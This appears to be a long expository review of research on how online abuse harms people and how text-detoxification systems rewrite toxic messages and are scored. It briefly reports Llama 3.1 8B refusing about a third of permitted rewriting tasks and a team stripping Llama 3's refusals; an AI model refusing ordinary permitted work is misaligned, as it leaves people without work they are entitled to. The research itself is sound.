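The evidence comes mainly from people's own accounts. In a 2017 poll of women in eight countries for Amnesty International, 76% of those who had experienced abuse or harassment on social media had changed how they used it. About a third had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. Julie Posetti and colleagues surveyed 901 journalists in 125 countries for the UNESCO report *The Chilling* (2021). Of the women, 73% had experienced online violence in the course of their work, 30% said they responded by censoring themselves on social media, and 20% withdrew from all online interaction. The researchers recruited the journalists through professional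 networks, and those who had experienced abuse may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages don't describe women journalists as a whole.

In an ADL survey, 41% of Jewish adults said they had changed their online behaviour to avoid being recognised as Jewish. The survey took place a few months after the Hamas attack on Israel of October 2023, so fear of violence offline may have influenced them as much as anything they read online. The Jerusalem Post reported that 47% of Muslim Americans in the same survey had experienced online harassment.

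None of these surveys has a comparison group, so they can't show how many respondents would have posted less anyway. But respondents are better placed to know why they stopped posting than why they became depressed, so their explanations deserve some weight.

### From online hate to offline violence

Some of the harm may reach people who never saw the messages. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. In weeks with more posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, attacks increased more in towns with many Facebook users than in towns with few. This pattern largely disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages.

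The outages make the study much stronger evidence than a plain correlation. Towns with many Facebook users may differ from others in many ways, but a technical fault has little to do with how residents feel about refugees. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), Müller and Schwarz used a different chance event. Twitter first became popular at a festival in Texas in 2007, and the home counties of early users who attended had more Twitter users years later. After Donald Trump began his first presidential campaign, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in counties with high Twitter use.

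*Hate in the Machine* (2020), by Matthew Williams and colleagues, matched hateful tweets about Black and Muslim people in London with police records by area and month. It found more racially and religiously aggravated crime where and when there were more such tweets. This simpler design makes a common cause harder to exclude. *Disquieted by online hate* notes that hate spreads fast online after events such as terrorist attacks. The same events can also provoke violence directly.

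Politer wording probably would not have prevented much of this. In the German study, Müller and Schwarz counted posts that mentioned refugees, whatever their tone. A calm post claiming that refugees are dangerous would count as much as a furious one and might persuade more people.

### Wording and targeting

How much rewriting could help a target depends on how much of the harm comes from a message's words. Rewriting can't change the fact that someone chose to send the message, or how many others did the same.

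None of the cyberbullying studies above measures the two separately, and some barely measure wording at all. Nagata and colleagues asked children whether someone had been "trying on purpose to harm you or be mean to you online". A child could say yes because of an insult, a humiliating photograph or a false rumour written in civil language. Kasturiratna and colleagues define cyberbullying to include shutting someone out of an online group and threatening to publish intimate pictures. The correlations with distress therefore include many harms that a rewriting system would not prevent.

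Words are still a large part of the cyberbullying that children experience. In the Turkish statistics, 80.3% of cyberbullied children had received hurtful messages. Rewriting wouldn't make all of these messages harmless, because a message can be hurtful for what it reveals or claims.

Shahrour and Ibrahim come closest to answering this question. Summarising interviews and other qualitative research, they report that young people judge cyberbullying by the type of message, whether the bullying seems intended, how public and frequent it is, whether they can control it and how well adults respond. They add that strangers can copy a single post and the victim can reread it, so one message may have the same effect as many. This research covers what young people think matters, which is not quite the same as what harms them.

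An older experiment shows that a target can suffer without any abusive words. For *Cyberostracism* (2000), Kipling Williams, Christopher Cheung and Wilma Choi had 1,486 people play an online game of catch with what they believed were two other players. Nobody insulted the participants, but the more the others left them out, the worse they felt and the less they felt they belonged. The effect was brief and the stakes were trivial, so the experiment doesn't show how exclusion compares with a month of insults.

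To separate the effects of wording from those of targeting, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could give participants the same criticism in abusive or civil language, either once in private or repeatedly in front of an audience. Experiments that hid toxic posts from readers can't separate these effects, because hiding a post removes both the words and the targeting. An ethical experiment could use only mild abuse, so researchers could learn little from it about threats or months-long campaigns.

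Until someone runs such a test, the examples are the best guide. When a stranger writes a single "you are an idiot" in an argument about a plan, the insult may well cause most of the harm, and a rewrite could remove it. A rewrite could not help in the same way with the daily "Nice haircut" messages, because they contain no insult.

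## How do rewriting systems work?

Rewriting should work well on a message like "This is a stupid plan and you are an idiot for backing it", because the objection is easy to state without the insult. A system still has to find the abusive words and remove them while keeping the objection. Researchers began by swapping or relearning words, and now often have a large language model write several versions and pick the best. Methods from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, but their mistakes explain much about the newer ones. The outputs below come from real systems, except those for the sentence about the plan, which are invented.

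### Replacing toxic words

The crudest method deletes every word on a list and leaves gaps in the sentence. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) presented CondBERT, a system that filled the gaps in four steps. It used BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words in ordinary text.

1. A simple classifier gave each word a weight for how strongly it suggested toxicity. CondBERT hid the words with high weights: "This is a ___ plan and you are an ___ for backing it."
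2. BERT proposed words for each gap, such as "good", "bad" and "stupid" for the first one.
3. CondBERT ranked the proposals again, favouring words close in meaning to the hidden word and penalising toxic ones.
4. It inserted the winners: "This is a bad plan and you are an amateur for backing it."

The second step can reverse the writer's opinion, because praise fits between "This is a" and "plan" as well as criticism does. The ranking therefore has to favor candidates that preserve that opinion.

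The same paper presented ParaGeDi, which rewrote the whole sentence using a paraphraser, a model that restates sentences in other words. Before the paraphraser added each word, a small language model estimated how likely each possible word was in toxic text and in clean text, and ParaGeDi raised the probability of words more typical of clean text. It produced ten versions and kept the least toxic. If two of them were "This plan is bad and you're silly to support it" and "You support an unusual plan", ParaGeDi would probably keep the second, though the first is much closer to what the writer thinks.

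Logacheva and colleagues later ran several systems on the comment "your types of examples are idiotic":

| System | Output |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "your types of examples are." |
| CondBERT | "your types of examples are very interesting." |
| ParaGeDi | "Your types of examples are weird." |
| Model trained on human rewrites | "Your types of examples are not good." |

CondBERT turned one criticism into what looks like praise, and ParaGeDi made the same criticism vague. In the same comparison, ParaGeDi turned a refusal to obey into "I'll do what you say".

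CondBERT also gave a word the same weight in every sentence, so it missed abuse that depends on context. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, tried to fix this by comparing a model trained on toxic text with one trained on clean text. They made two extra copies of BART, a language model that had learned to restore damaged sentences, and trained the "expert" copy on 1 million non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" copy on 100,000 toxic ones.

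MaRCo hides each word of the sentence in turn, and both trained copies predict what belongs there. In "This is a stupid ___", they would make similar predictions, such as "plan" or "idea". In "This is a ___ plan", the anti-expert would lean towards "stupid" and the expert towards "good". MaRCo measures the disagreement at word $i$ as

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^+ \| P^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^- \| P^+),$$

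where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that the expert and anti-expert give to each possible word. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \| B) = \sum_x A(x) \log \frac{A(x)}{B(x)}$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose there were only two possible words. If the expert gave them 90% and 10% and the anti-expert 10% and 90%, the distance would be 1.76. If the expert gave 60% and 40% and the anti-expert 50% each, it would be 0.02. MaRCo divides each distance by the sentence's average and hides the words that come out above a threshold, here "stupid" and "idiot".

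To fill a gap, it combines the scores of all three models:

$$z + \alpha_1 z^+ - \alpha_2 z^-.$$

The unmodified copy supplies $z$ and has the original sentence as its input, so it tends to repeat the original word. The expert's score $z^+$ counts in favour of a word and the anti-expert's score $z^-$ counts against it. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly. With both weights at 1 and made-up scores for three words, the first gap might look like this:

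| Word | Unmodified copy | Expert | Anti-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| bad | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| great | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Converting the totals into probabilities gives "bad" 67%, "great" 24% and "stupid" 9%. The unmodified copy alone would have given "stupid" 95%. "Great" gets a fairly high probability because the expert learned from clean comments, which contain plenty of praise. MaRCo could therefore still reverse the writer's opinion.

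MaRCo's advantage was that it could react to words that are harmless in other contexts. Given a complaint about "so many black people around", MaRCo wrote "so many people around". CondBERT wrote "so many other nice people around", and ParaGeDi dropped the complaint altogether. When crowd workers compared pairs of rewrites, they picked MaRCo's as the less toxic about twice as often as either rival's. However, they weren't judging whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and in this example MaRCo turned a complaint about black people into one about crowds.

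### Learning from unpaired text

A system that replaces words one at a time can't easily restructure a sentence. Melnyk and colleagues had already tried in 2018 to train a network that rewrites whole sentences. Their data consisted of offensive sentences and a much larger number of inoffensive ones, but the sentences weren't paired, so the network had no human rewrites to imitate.

Their network had an encoder, which turned a sentence into a series of numbers, and a decoder, which turned the numbers back into a sentence in a chosen style. Training on the sentence about the plan would go roughly as follows. The decoder first reconstructs the sentence in its original, offensive style, and any difference from the original counts as an error. It then produces an inoffensive version, perhaps "This is a big plan and you are a guy for backing it", and a classifier scores whether the result is inoffensive.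 Finally, the network converts this version back into the offensive style. If the result matches the original sentence, the inoffensive version presumably kept its content.

Training reduces the sum of these errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reproducing the sentence directly, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}}$ is the error after the round trip. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ adds up the classifier's errors on the originals, the rewrites, and the sentences converted back.

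The network often replaced swear words with the same harmless word, such as "big" in "what big century are you living in?" and "life is so big cheap to some people." The round trip doesn't prevent this, because if the decoder has learned that "big" stands for a swear word, it can restore the original from a sentence that makes no sense to a reader.

The check was still useful. Melnyk and colleagues removed it, along with attention, the mechanism that lets the decoder draw on individual words of the original. The classifier then passed 100% of the rewritten tweets, up from 99.63%. But perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, rose from 163 to 752, and similarity to the originals fell from 0.947 to 0.876. A perfect classifier score is evidently weak evidence that a rewrite is good. Melnyk and colleagues also warned that their method would work only when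 a few particular words made the text offensive.

By 2021, researchers could start from models that already produced fluent English. Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, used one called T5. They took sentences from comments on about 50 news sites and used a classifier to pick out about 90,000 clearly toxic sentences and 5.7 million clearly civil ones. They hid 15% of the words in each sentence and trained T5 to restore the sentence, given a label marking it as toxic or civil. They kept the round trip but dropped the classifier from the training itself.

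After training, the model received toxic sentences with the label "civil". The rewrites were often good. A comment that blaming the Canadian government was "just stupid" came out as "just wrong", which is about as good as a human rewrite. In worse results, "Dubya was a moron", about George W. Bush, became "dubya was a republican", and a comment calling something the "most idiotic post" its writer had ever read became one calling it the "most important thing". The example sentence might similarly become "This is a great plan and you are right to back it."

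Laugier and colleagues checked 100 rewrites by hand and found invented content in 34% and unnecessary additions in 17%. They blame the training data for rewrites that reversed the original opinion. Toxic comments are negative more often than civil ones are, so a model that learns the difference between the two also learns to turn attacks into support.

### Learning from human rewrites

When a system learns from pairs of toxic sentences and civil rewrites, a person has already decided what each rewrite should keep. Laugier and colleagues tried to collect such pairs by asking five crowd workers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences. Only 427 of the 2,500 answers came from workers who thought the sentence could be rewritten and supplied a new version. The researchers concluded that the approach was difficult and expensive. A year later, Logacheva and colleagues had collected 20,437 rewrites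 of 12,610 sentences for their ParaDetox corpus, for a total of $811.55.

They managed this without experts by having crowd workers check each other. They divided the work into three tasks:

- Rewrite the sentence so that it isn't offensive and means the same, or explain why this can't be done.
- Compare a rewrite with its original and say whether they mean the same.
- Read a rewrite on its own and say whether it contains insults or swear words.

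Suppose three workers rewrite the sentence about the plan. "This is a plan" fails the second task because it drops the objection. "This is a bad plan and you are a fool for backing it" passes the second but fails the third. "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it" passes both and enters the corpus.

Workers on the first task earned two cents per page of five sentences, but only for rewrites that passed both checks. If they said a sentence couldn't be rewritten, they were paid only if another worker agreed. Three to five people did each check. Logacheva and colleagues combined the checkers' answers with a method that gives more weight to workers who usually agree with the others, and accepted only results with over 90% confidence. They started with 21,000 sentences, 7,000 each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's collections of comments, and got at least one accepted rewrite for about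 60% of them.

Workers mostly made small edits, about 1.4 per sentence. Common swear words accounted for roughly 28% of the edits in the Reddit sentences and 22% in the Twitter sentences, but only 3% in the Jigsaw sentences, which were also the hardest to rewrite. Some workers went too far and replaced ordinary words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, and a model trained on these pairs can learn to do the same.

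The training itself is straightforward. For an original $x$ and a human rewrite made up of the words $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the model adjusts itself to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

The model learns to give each word of the human rewrite a high probability, given the original message and the words so far. After "This is a", it learns to give "bad" a higher probability than "great", because a person rewrote "stupid" as "bad". Logacheva and colleagues trained BART this way, and their human judges found 76% of its rewrites acceptable in every respect, compared with 37% for ParaGeDi. This is strong evidence for training on pairs of originals and rewrites, although the test sentences came from the same corpus as the training data, which favours BART.

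A ParaDetox model depended on familiar spellings. In an example from *DetoxLLM* (2024), it left "what a rub_ish excuse for a reason" unchanged. People often disguise words this way to get past a word filter.

Automatic scores suggested that BART needed only about 1,000 pairs to do well, which made the approach affordable in other languages. Dementieva and colleagues adapted the three tasks to other languages in *MultiParaDetox*. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, using pairs that the researchers wrote by hand or hired native speakers to write. They needed far more toxic sentences than they could use. In German, only 1,103 of 3,521 could be rewritten, even though the project was limited to vulgar and profane language.

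### Pairs written by language models

Large language models can now write the pairs as well. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) made 16,000, divided equally among German, French, Spanish and Russian. They gave nine freely available models toxic sentences from existing datasets, along with ten example pairs. They then used a separate classifier to remove refusals and discarded any rewrite that didn't reduce the original's measured toxicity enough.

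For each sentence, they kept the remaining rewrite with the highest product of two scores, one for non-toxicity and one for similarity to the original. Multiplying the scores penalises both an exact copy of the sentence about the plan, which would score low on non-toxicity, and a refusal such as "I can't help with that", which would score low on similarity. The filtering was necessary because even the model that contributed the most accepted rewrites sometimes inserted Chinese characters into sentences in European languages.

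Moskovskiy and colleagues then trained the same model on either human or synthetic pairs. With 400 pairs per language, training on synthetic pairs worked at least as well, and with the full synthetic set it worked clearly better. But the final test measured toxicity and similarity in much the same way as the filter used to select the synthetic pairs, so the model may have partly learned to score well on those measures. GPT-4o also preferred the outputs of the model trained on the full synthetic set, by 59% to 19%, but GPT-4o is itself a language model.

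In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o-mini replaced the crowd workers more directly, carrying out all three ParaDetox tasks and producing 8,276 pairs for hate speech. This is cheap and spares people from reading thousands of hateful messages, but the checks are no longer independent. If GPT-4o-mini misses a stereotype when rewriting a sentence, it may well miss it again when checking the result, whereas a second crowd worker might have noticed it.

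Language models also edit differently from people. According to *Text Detoxification*, ChatGPT tends to rewrite entire sentences where a person might change two words. ChatGPT also wrote the training pairs for *DetoxLLM*. In one example from that paper, "shut up", with a swear word in the middle, became a request to "turn off the computer".

### Prompting and training large language models

Developers can have a large language model do the rewriting instead of having it write training data. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) and with instructions plus a few example pairs (few-shot prompting). For the sentence about the plan, a few-shot prompt would contain an instruction such as "rewrite this without toxic language and keep the meaning", several pairs, and then the sentence. The model needs no further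 training. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues first had GPT-4 describe features of existing pairs, such as their tone and level of toxicity, and then used these descriptions in the prompts.

Examples in a prompt can also lead a model to lose the writer's point. In one of the five pairs in a prompt from *Text Detoxification*, the original sentence accuses the Catholic Church of being more welcoming to an unrepentant rapist than to a married gay person. The rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people", which makes a different, less specific accusation and no longer mentions the treatment of gay people.

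Prompted models may also refuse to rewrite abusive text. When prompted with those five examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, refused 213 of the 671 test sentences. The researchers therefore trained the model further, in two stages.

They first trained it on human pairs, as Logacheva and colleagues had done with BART, but used only a fifth of the ParaDetox training set. They also left out pairs whose two halves had a similarity score below 0.5, because some human rewrites had drifted from the original. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. This stage needs toxic sentences but no human rewrites. For an original $s$ and a rewrite $o$, the reward was

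$$R(s,o) = \lambda \cdot \text{NonToxic}(o) + \text{Sim}(s,o).$$

One program estimated the probability that the rewrite was non-toxic, and another measured its similarity to the original. The weight $\lambda$ set the balance between the two scores.

The model wrote four rewrites of each sentence. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each reward with the average for the group and divided the difference by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage. Here is how that might look for the plan, with invented scores and $\lambda = 1$:

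| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it." | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 1.39 |
| "This is a plan and you are backing it." | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| "Thank you for sharing your plan." | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.36 | −0.78 |
| "This is a stupid plan and you are wrong to back it." | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 | −1.11 |

Training makes rewrites with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from its state after the first stage. In this example, the best rewrite rightly gets the largest increase. But "This is a plan and you are backing it" also becomes more likely, even though it drops the objection, because it scores above the group's average.

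If all four rewrites earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that sentence. The researchers think this is why using more human pairs in the first stage didn't help. A model that has memorised good answers produces four similar rewrites, so their rewards differ little.

The finished model scored higher than the human rewrites on the standard automatic measures. I am wary of concluding that it writes better than people, because its reward in training consisted of two closely related measures.

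 Fluency, which the reward left out, was also slightly lower than after ordinary training on pairs.

### Writing several versions and choosing one

A system doesn't have to rely on a single attempt. ParaGeDi already wrote ten versions, but by keeping the least toxic it favoured those that said the least. *AMEND* describes a more careful way to choose. One language model writes three versions of a message, with a different instruction for each role:

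- The minimal editor replaces or removes toxic words and leaves the rest alone: "This is a bad plan and you are foolish for backing it."
- The tone rewriter keeps the writer's stance but makes the hostility firm and civil: "I think this is a bad plan, and you are wrong to back it."
- The semantic paraphraser may restructure the sentence but must preserve facts, negations and requests: "Backing this plan is a mistake, because it is a bad one."

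Three critics then score each version from 0 to 1. One estimates the remaining toxicity ($T$) and lists any toxic words, one estimates how much of the meaning survives ($S$), and one rates fluency ($F$). The critics are separate prompts to the same model. These prompts omit the name of the role that produced the version, so a label such as "minimal editor" can't influence the score.

A version is eligible only if $S$ is at least 0.72 and $F$ is at least 0.70. The system ranks the eligible versions by

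$$U = 0.55(1-T) + 0.30S + 0.15F.$$

The order matters because more than half of $U$ depends on toxicity. The following example uses invented scores to compare two possible rewrites of the sentence about the plan. Candidate A is "There are many plans to choose from, and everyone is welcome to back one." Candidate B is "This is a bad plan and you are foolish for backing it."

| | $T$ | $S$ | $F$ | $U$ | Eligible? |
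|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.851 | No, $S$ is below 0.72 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.815 | Yes |

For A, the sum is $0.55 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.98 = 0.851$. For B, it is $0.55 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.90 = 0.815$. A would win on the sum alone, even though it changes the subject. With its other scores unchanged, A would still win with a meaning score as low as 0.44. The rule removes A before the ranking, so B wins.

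Multiplying the scores, as Moskovskiy and colleagues did, would also favour B here. A threshold is stricter, because a version with a meaning score of 0.71 fails however polite it is. If no version is eligible, the system keeps the one that came closest, but only as a starting point for repair.

B still contains "foolish". If the toxicity critic lists that word, the faster version of the system, AMEND Lite, sends B back to the minimal editor once, with the word marked. The editor might return "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it." The system accepts the repair only if it meets both thresholds and either lowers the toxicity score or leaves fewer toxic words without raising the score. An earlier version allowed up to three full rounds, but they added almost nothing, and in one case the toxicity score jumped from 0.08 to 0.78 between rounds.

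In a test on 100 ParaDetox sentences, choosing among the three roles gave an average combined score of 0.589, better than the 0.539 from the best single role. Small edits were often enough, as the minimal editor supplied 57% of the chosen versions, but the tone rewriter supplied 36% and the semantic paraphraser 7%.

The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the thresholds, because *AMEND* reports no comparison between the rule and the plain sum on the same candidates. The gain could come just from having three versions to choose from. The evaluation also relied on a list of toxic words and a count of the words each result shared with a human rewrite. No human judged the results, so the evaluation could easily miss a polite insult or a reversed opinion.

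The thresholds are also only as reliable as the critics' scores. If the meaning critic scored "This is a great plan and you are right to back it" at 0.80 because most of the words match, the rule would let it through. The critics in the test ran on a small model with about 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might make fewer such mistakes. Speed is another problem if the system is to be used while a person is typing. On the Apple computer used for the test, AMEND Lite took an average of 38 seconds per sentence, even though it reused some of the critics' earlier work.

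## How are rewrites scored, and how good are current systems?

The best rewriting systems score about as well as people in English by most measures, but in Amharic they score only slightly higher than a program that returns every message unchanged. These results depend on how the rewrites are scored. Programs do most of the scoring because people would take too long. For example, the 2025 competition between detoxification systems received 26 submissions for its final phase, and a complete entry contained 9,000 rewrites.

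### The three measures

Researchers score each rewrite from 0 to 1 on non-toxicity, content preservation and fluency. The details vary, but the multilingual competitions at the CLEF conference in 2024 and 2025 are a good guide to common practice.

To score non-toxicity, the organisers trained a classifier on about 5,000 labelled texts per language. In 2024, a rewrite's score was the classifier's estimate of the probability that it was non-toxic. For 2025, Dementieva and colleagues trained a new classifier and added two rules. A rewrite gets 0 if the classifier rates it as more toxic than the original, and 1 if it rates it as less toxic than a rewrite by a person.

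For content preservation, a language model called LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}.$$

This is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the sentences have little in common. In 2024 the organisers compared each rewrite only with its original. But the original contains the insult, so removing it lowers the similarity even if everything else survives. The 2025 score also takes a human rewrite into account. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, give the weights:

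$$\text{SIM} = 0.4 \cos(\text{original}, \text{rewrite}) + 0.6 \cos(\text{human rewrite}, \text{rewrite}).$$

A rewrite with a similarity of 0.80 to the original and 0.95 to the human version would score $0.32 + 0.57 = 0.89$.

For fluency, the 2024 competition used ChrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a rewrite shares with the human one. This is an odd choice, because a fluent rewrite can share few of them. Suppose a person rewrote the sentence about the plan as "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it." A system that wrote "Supporting it would be a mistake" would get a low ChrF score, even though that is good English. The abusive original would score quite well because it shares most of its text with the human version. In 2025 the organisers switched to XCOMET-lite, a model designed to grade translations, which takes the original, the system's rewrite and the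 human rewrite together as input.

### The joint score

The joint score, $J$, combines the measures by multiplying them for each rewrite and averaging the results over all $n$ sentences:

$$J = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TOX}_i \cdot \text{SIM}_i \cdot \text{FL}_i.$$

Despite its name, $\text{TOX}$ is the score for non-toxicity, so higher is better. Here is the calculation for a system that has rewritten two sentences, with invented scores:

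| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it." | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| "That was a stupid speech and you're an idiot for giving it." | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The joint score is $(0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405$. If the organisers averaged the three measures instead, the second rewrite would get 0.63, even though it is still an insult.

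Multiplying the three measures also makes scores look low. A system that scored 0.9 on every measure for every sentence would have a $J$ of 0.729. The highest automatic score on the nine main languages in 2025 was 0.685, which works out to about 0.88 on each measure if the system did equally well on all three.

A joint score doesn't show what went wrong. If two systems have perfect scores except that one gets 0.5 for non-toxicity and the other gets 0.5 for similarity, they have the same $J$. The first would leave insults in the messages, and the second would misrepresent what the writer thinks.

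### Copying and deleting

Organisers include some trivial programs in their results to check that the scoring works. One copies the original. Another deletes every word on a list of toxic words. In their study of nine languages, Dementieva and colleagues report how these did on each of the 2024 measures in English:

| Method | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency (ChrF) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
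| Copying | 0.090 | 0.999 | 0.670 | 0.061 |
| Deleting | 0.662 | 0.956 | 0.691 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step prompt | 0.985 | 0.682 | 0.454 | 0.326 |
| Human rewrites | 0.864 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.711 |

Copying gets an almost perfect score for similarity, but multiplication pulls its joint score down to nearly nothing.

Deleting the offensive words is harder to catch. It raises the non-toxicity score without any rewriting. The fluency score should reflect the damage to the grammar but doesn't, because the sentence still shares most of its letters with the human rewrite. Deletion therefore scored much higher than GPT-4. In one example, the original uses a swear word to say that nobody cared. Deletion left "and nobody gave a", while GPT-4 wrote "and nobody cared", which I think most readers would prefer.

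The scoring also gives human rewrites an advantage, which explains some of their lead over systems in the table. Their fluency score is a perfect 1.000 because the program compared each one with itself. The 2025 measures probably favour them too, since 60% of the similarity score comes from closeness to the human version.

Copying scored much higher under the new measures of 2025, averaging a $J$ of 0.475 on the same nine languages. The rule that gives 0 to a rewrite more toxic than its original doesn't apply to a copy, which is exactly as toxic. A system that scored 0.5 in 2025 may therefore have achieved almost nothing, so it makes more sense to measure progress from the score for copying than from zero.

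### The 2024 competition and its human raters

The 2024 competition covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. For each language, the organisers had 1,000 toxic sentences with human rewrites, and they kept 600 of these for the final test. English and Russian also had thousands of training pairs from earlier projects. Besides systems that copied or deleted, the organisers entered two more elaborate ones for comparison. One translated each sentence into English, detoxified it and translated it back. The other was mT5, a multilingual model that they trained on 400 pairs per language.

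The team SmurfCat had the best automatic score, 0.523, compared with 0.608 for the human rewrites. It trained a related model, mT0, on human and translated pairs, then trained it further to prefer better rewrites over worse ones. When the model produced several candidates, SmurfCat picked the one that scored best on non-toxicity and similarity. The organisers noted that some teams had optimised their systems for the scoring measures, which were public.

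They then asked crowd workers to rate 100 sentences per language from 17 of the entries. The raters preferred a different system, SomethingAwful, which scored 0.774, compared with 0.851 for the human rewrites. Its developers altered Llama 3 so that it would not refuse to handle abusive text, then prompted it with ten example pairs. SmurfCat came second with 0.741, so the automatic measures had at least identified a good system.

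The automatic scores were sometimes badly wrong for individual languages. In English, the entry that raters scored highest came from a team called cake, which prompted the chatbot Kimi with examples. Raters gave it 0.907, compared with 0.885 for human rewrites and 0.470 for deletion. Its automatic score was only 0.408, lower than the 0.447 for deletion.

Programs gave the human rewrites in Chinese a score of 0.201, while raters gave them 0.925. For Hindi, the scores were 0.298 and 0.965. The main cause was the classifier, which gave the human rewrites in Chinese an average non-toxicity score of 0.266, although people had written and checked them to be inoffensive. From the automatic scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that abusive messages in Chinese are nearly impossible to rewrite.

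The raters' scores also have a weakness, because a rewrite only had to match or improve on the original. It got full marks for non-toxicity if the raters thought it less offensive than the original, and full marks for fluency if they thought it read at least as well. "You are a fool for backing it" could pass both tests as a rewrite of a sentence containing "idiot". High scores therefore show that the systems improved the messages, but not that the results were civil enough to post.

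### The 2025 competition

In 2025 the organisers kept the nine languages, released 400 training pairs in each, and added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). They released none for the six new languages, so teams had to rely on what their systems had learned from the original nine. According to Dang and D'Elia, the competition covered only explicit toxicity, not sarcasm, coded hate or passive-aggressive remarks. The results therefore concern the kind of abuse that is easiest to rewrite.

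After the competition, Dementieva and colleagues scored the entries again with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades rewrites in place of human raters. They took a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it on ratings that people had given in the 2024 competition and an earlier Russian one. The judge replaced the classifier and the similarity measure, while XCOMET-lite continued to score fluency. The joint scores were as follows:

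| | Automatic, nine languages | Judge, nine languages | Automatic, six new languages | Judge, six new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| mT0, trained on pairs | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| o3-mini, instructions only | 0.562 | 0.676 | 0.484 | 0.559 |
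| Deleting | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.525 |
| Copying | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.482 | 0.429 |

Dang and D'Elia's system, GemDetox, ranked first on the automatic measures in both groups of languages. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 18,000 pairs, most of which came from machine translation or from the model itself. For each new message, GemDetox found the three most similar toxic sentences in its collection and put them in the prompt with their rewrites. It also marked the toxic words and told the model to identify the toxic elements, work out the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result.

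Dang and D'Elia's figures suggest that model size mattered more than the examples and step-by-step instructions they credit with much of the improvement. On the languages with training pairs, adding examples to the prompt of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma raised $J$ from 0.562 to 0.584. Switching to the 12-billion-parameter version raised it to 0.643. The step-by-step instructions added only 0.007, and further training raised the score to 0.692 on the development data.

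Under the LLM judge, GemDetox fell to third place in both groups, behind the human rewrites and only one other system. Its lead over MetaDetox in the automatic scoring on the nine languages had been just 0.0002, which any change in the scoring could have reversed. GemDetox still has the highest average judge score of any system across all 15 languages, at 0.767 against 0.764 for MetaDetox.

GemDetox's success on the automatic metrics may be partly due to how it chose its answers. It wrote three versions of each message and kept the one with the highest $J$. Selecting by the formula that determines the ranking can raise the score without making the rewrites better for readers. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because MetaDetox also chose among its versions by similarity and toxicity, and it rose under the judge.

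The change in the gap between systems and people matters more than the change in ranking. On the nine languages, the best system was 0.169 behind the human rewrites according to the automatic measures, and 0.010 behind according to the judge. Both methods scored the same system outputs, so any estimate of how close machines are to human performance depends heavily on the scoring method.

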